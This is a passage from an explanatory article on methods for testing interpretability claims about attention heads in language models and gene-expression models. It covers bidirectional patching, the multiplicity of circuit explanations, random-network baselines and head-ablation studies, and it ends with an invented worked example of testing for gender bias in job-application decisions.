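Comparing a head's effects in both directions between two prompts measures how much those effects depend on the rest of the model. Researchers ranked the heads of GPT-2 Small by their effects in each direction. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.92 when the prompts differed only in a swapped name. When the second prompt used three unrelated names, the correlation fell to 0.51, and to 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 Medium.

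Mathematical analysis shows that interactions are limited when the two prompts produce similar internal values. This helps explain why direct and indirect effects nearly added up to the total effect when Vig and colleagues replaced "she" with "he". Matched applications should have the same advantage, but it isn't guaranteed. On a set of prompts about gender bias, the correlation was only 0.60, so patching in both directions is worthwhile.

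The effects of individual heads also don't always add up. In GPT-2 small, replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered the preference for "Mary" less than replacing only the 26 heads known to be responsible for it did. Self-repair, described earlier, is another reason to test heads together as well as one at a time.

### Several explanations for one network

Suppose a model outputs "yes" whenever head A or head B detects a man's name, and both heads detect every such name. Removing either head alone doesn't change the model's answers, and keeping only A or only B reproduces them perfectly. Explaining the answers by A is as simple as explaining them by B, so preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help choose between them.

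This example adapts one in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which also gives a solution. Switching on either A or B alone for a woman's application produces a "yes", so a correct explanation must include both. But in a large network, researchers may not know which interventions would distinguish between the candidate explanations.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the possible explanations for a tiny network with two hidden layers of three neurons, which computed whether exactly one of two inputs was 1. Eighty-five parts of the network could each compute this perfectly alone, and each part had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000.

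Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these networks differ drastically from language models. They also found fewer explanations for networks they trained on several functions at once, so a model that performs many tasks may be less ambiguous.

Language models have a related problem, though. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) used two automated methods to find the attention heads and feed-forward layers that matter for six tasks in five models with two to four billion parameters. For the same task, only 23% of the components that either method selected were selected by both, compared with a 56% overlap between one method's selections for two different tasks.

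Removing the components selected for a task did more damage than removing the same number of random components of the same type. But with one of the methods, removing the selected components lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 points more than removing components selected for other tasks. A random control therefore can't show that heads are specific to bias. Researchers also need to check which other abilities the model loses when those heads are removed.

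Some methods even produce explanations when there is nothing to explain. The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Without a correction for multiple comparisons, their analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to emotion.

In a similar test of BERT, researchers trained small classifiers to predict a film review's sentiment from the model's internal vectors. The classifiers beat chance at every layer, but they were not significantly better at any layer than classifiers trained on vectors from 100 copies of BERT with random parameters. Even a random network gives different words different vectors, which a classifier can learn to associate with good or bad reviews.

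The test calculates

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of random networks and k is the number that score at least as high as the trained one. With 20 random networks and none scoring as high, p is 0.048. The same comparison would suit attention statistics, because a difference between names that also appears in random networks can't come from anything the model has learned.

### Attention in models of gene activity

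Biologists face a similar question with models that process genes much as language models process words. Some researchers treat attention from one gene to another as a sign that the first regulates the second. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tested whether attention in Geneformer, a model with 316 million parameters, could predict which other genes would change their activity in experiments that had silenced one gene at a time.

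Attention had an AUROC of 0.70, where 0.5 is chance, and so did a simple correlation between the genes' activity. But the variance of each gene's activity, which contains no information about pairs of genes, scored 0.88. Three such features together scored 0.895, and adding attention lowered this by 0.0004. Attention had seemed informative because it partly reflected which genes vary a lot. In language models, word frequency, length and position could make attention seem informative in the same way.

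Kendiukhov then ranked Geneformer's 324 heads by how well their attention matched known regulation. Removing the top 50 lowered the score from 0.704 to 0.701, which was not statistically significant. Removing 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697, a small but significant drop. The top heads therefore seemed less important than random ones.

This comparison may understate the importance of the top heads. The score before any heads were removed equals the score for attention in layer 13, and removing every head in layer 14 left it exactly unchanged. If Kendiukhov calculated the score from attention in layer 13, removing heads in later layers couldn't affect it. Attention matched known regulation best in late layers, so many of the top heads may be in layers after 13, while random heads would include some from early layers. Random heads from the same layers as the top heads would be a better control.

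Kendiukhov checked that the interventions changed the model's internal vectors, which rules out one trivial reason for finding no effect. But Kendiukhov acknowledges that the study has no decisive positive control. The simple baselines are stronger evidence against inferring gene regulation from attention, because they don't depend on removing heads.

### Removing heads that predicted correct code

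In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) tested whether attention could predict when a model completes Java code correctly. They used three StarCoder2 models with 3 to 15 billion parameters and grouped each head's attention patterns by visual similarity. A classifier using these groups distinguished correct from incorrect completions with 55% to 70% accuracy, depending on the task, compared with 50% for guessing.

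The researchers then zeroed the heads that had contributed most to the classifier's predictions and retested the model on 1,000 completions it had got right and 1,000 it had got wrong. If heads associated with correct completions helped to produce them, removing those heads should have lowered accuracy. Instead, removing a small number of them raised it, and so did removing heads associated with errors. The largest net gain was 271 correct completions, or 13.6% of the 2,000.

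Removing hundreds of these heads made every correct completion wrong and corrected none of the incorrect ones. Removing random heads caused a more gradual decline. So the classifier had found heads that mattered, but whether a head was associated with right or wrong answers didn't predict the effect of removing it. Katzy and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that removing a few heads settles a competition between different ways of completing the code.

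The gain might be much smaller in normal use, because the test set was built so that half of its cases were errors. Suppose the intervention corrects 300 of the 1,000 errors and spoils 29 of the 1,000 correct answers, a net gain of 271. In a model that is usually right 90% of the time, the same rates would raise accuracy by only 0.4 points.

In much smaller models, too, a head's attention pattern can suggest the opposite of its actual effect. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes some heads whose attention patterns reflected the nested structure of a sequence. Replacing one type of these patterns with uniform attention made models rely more on nested structure, not less.

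### A worked example

Suppose researchers find that an open model attends 1.4 times as much to men's names as to women's in job applications, and conclude that it favours men. The test below and all its numbers are invented.

Researchers first test the model's behaviour. They write 2,000 applications in two versions that differ only in the first name, one a man's and the other a woman's, and ask the model whether to invite the applicant. The score is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no", and the gap is the man's score minus the woman's, averaged across the applications. They also swap one woman's name for another to see how much scores vary when gender stays the same. If the gap is near zero or favours women, the claim that the model favours men has already failed.

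They use 500 applications to design the test and set aside the other 1,500. In the first 500, the gap is 0.30. If "yes" and "no" were otherwise equally likely, the probability of "yes" would be 54% for men and 46% for women.

Next, they try to remove the confounds. They choose names that are equally common and have the same number of tokens, and put them in the same position. They measure attention with and without the first token to account for the attention sink, and repeat the measurement on 20 copies of the model with random parameters. The ratio stays at 1.4 with matched names. If it had fallen to 1.0, gender would no longer be a good explanation for the original ratio.

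The heads are chosen by exchanging attention weights between the two versions, in both directions, and selecting the 20 heads that affect the gap most. This method doesn't rely on attribution scores, which agreed only weakly with the effects of removing heads in the models that judge answers. The selected heads give men's names an average weight of 0.21 and women's names 0.15.

The intervention gives both names in a pair the same weight in these heads and rescales the other weights to keep the sum at 1:

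new name weight = (man's weight + woman's weight) / 2

new weight on another token = old weight × (1 − new name weight) / (1 − old name weight)

The value vectors stay the same, so this tests the attention weights themselves. Both weights move to 0.18 on average, which is well within the normal range.

Before using the other 1,500 applications, the researchers write down what would count as support for the claim. The gap must shrink by at least a third, and by more than it does with 95% of random sets of heads. If the 95% confidence interval for the reduction lies entirely below a sixth of the gap, the result counts against the claim. They treat any other result as inconclusive.

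For the matched random control, they draw 200 sets of 20 heads from the same layers and change the weights on the names by the same amounts. One set would not be enough, because results varied widely among Alam's random sets. As a second control, they use the selected heads to change attention to the applicant's town instead of the name. They also check that the model still prefers strong applications to weak ones.

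The positive control uses a copy of the model altered so that the logit of "yes" rises by twice the selected heads' average weight on the name. This adds 0.42 for men and 0.30 for women, creating a gap of 0.12 that the intervention should remove. If it doesn't, the test is faulty and a negative result is uninformative. Passing the control shows that the procedure can detect an effect of this size, though attention may affect the original model's answers less directly.

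The table gives two possible results on the 1,500 new applications, whose names the researchers did not use when choosing the heads.

| Measurement | Result that supports the claim | Result that refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of attention, men's to women's names | 1.4 → 1.0 | 1.4 → 1.0 |
| Gap between men and women | 0.30 → 0.12 | 0.30 → 0.29 |
| Reduction in the gap (95% interval) | 0.18 (0.16 to 0.20) | 0.01 (−0.01 to 0.03) |
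| Reduction with random heads (middle 95% of sets) | −0.03 to 0.04 | −0.03 to 0.04 |
| Reduction when attention to the town changes | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Planted gap removed, out of 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Gap between strong and weak applications | 2.10 → 2.06 | 2.10 → 2.08 |

The first row confirms that attention moved, so a failed intervention can't explain the second result. The researchers measure attention at the last token, where the model gives its answer, and at earlier positions.

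In the first result, unequal attention to the names accounts for 60% of the gap. If none of the 200 random sets reduces the gap as much, p is 1/201, or about 0.005.

In the second case, the model still favours men, but not because these heads attend more to men's names. The cause could be the information the heads take from the names, or other parts of the model. Before ruling out these attention weights as the cause, the researchers should repeat the test with later heads held at their normal outputs, in case self-repair hid an effect.

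A supporting result would still apply only to first names and invitations. To extend it, the researchers would test the same 20 heads on salary estimates, and then on applications that indicate gender in another way, such as by mentioning membership of a women's football club.
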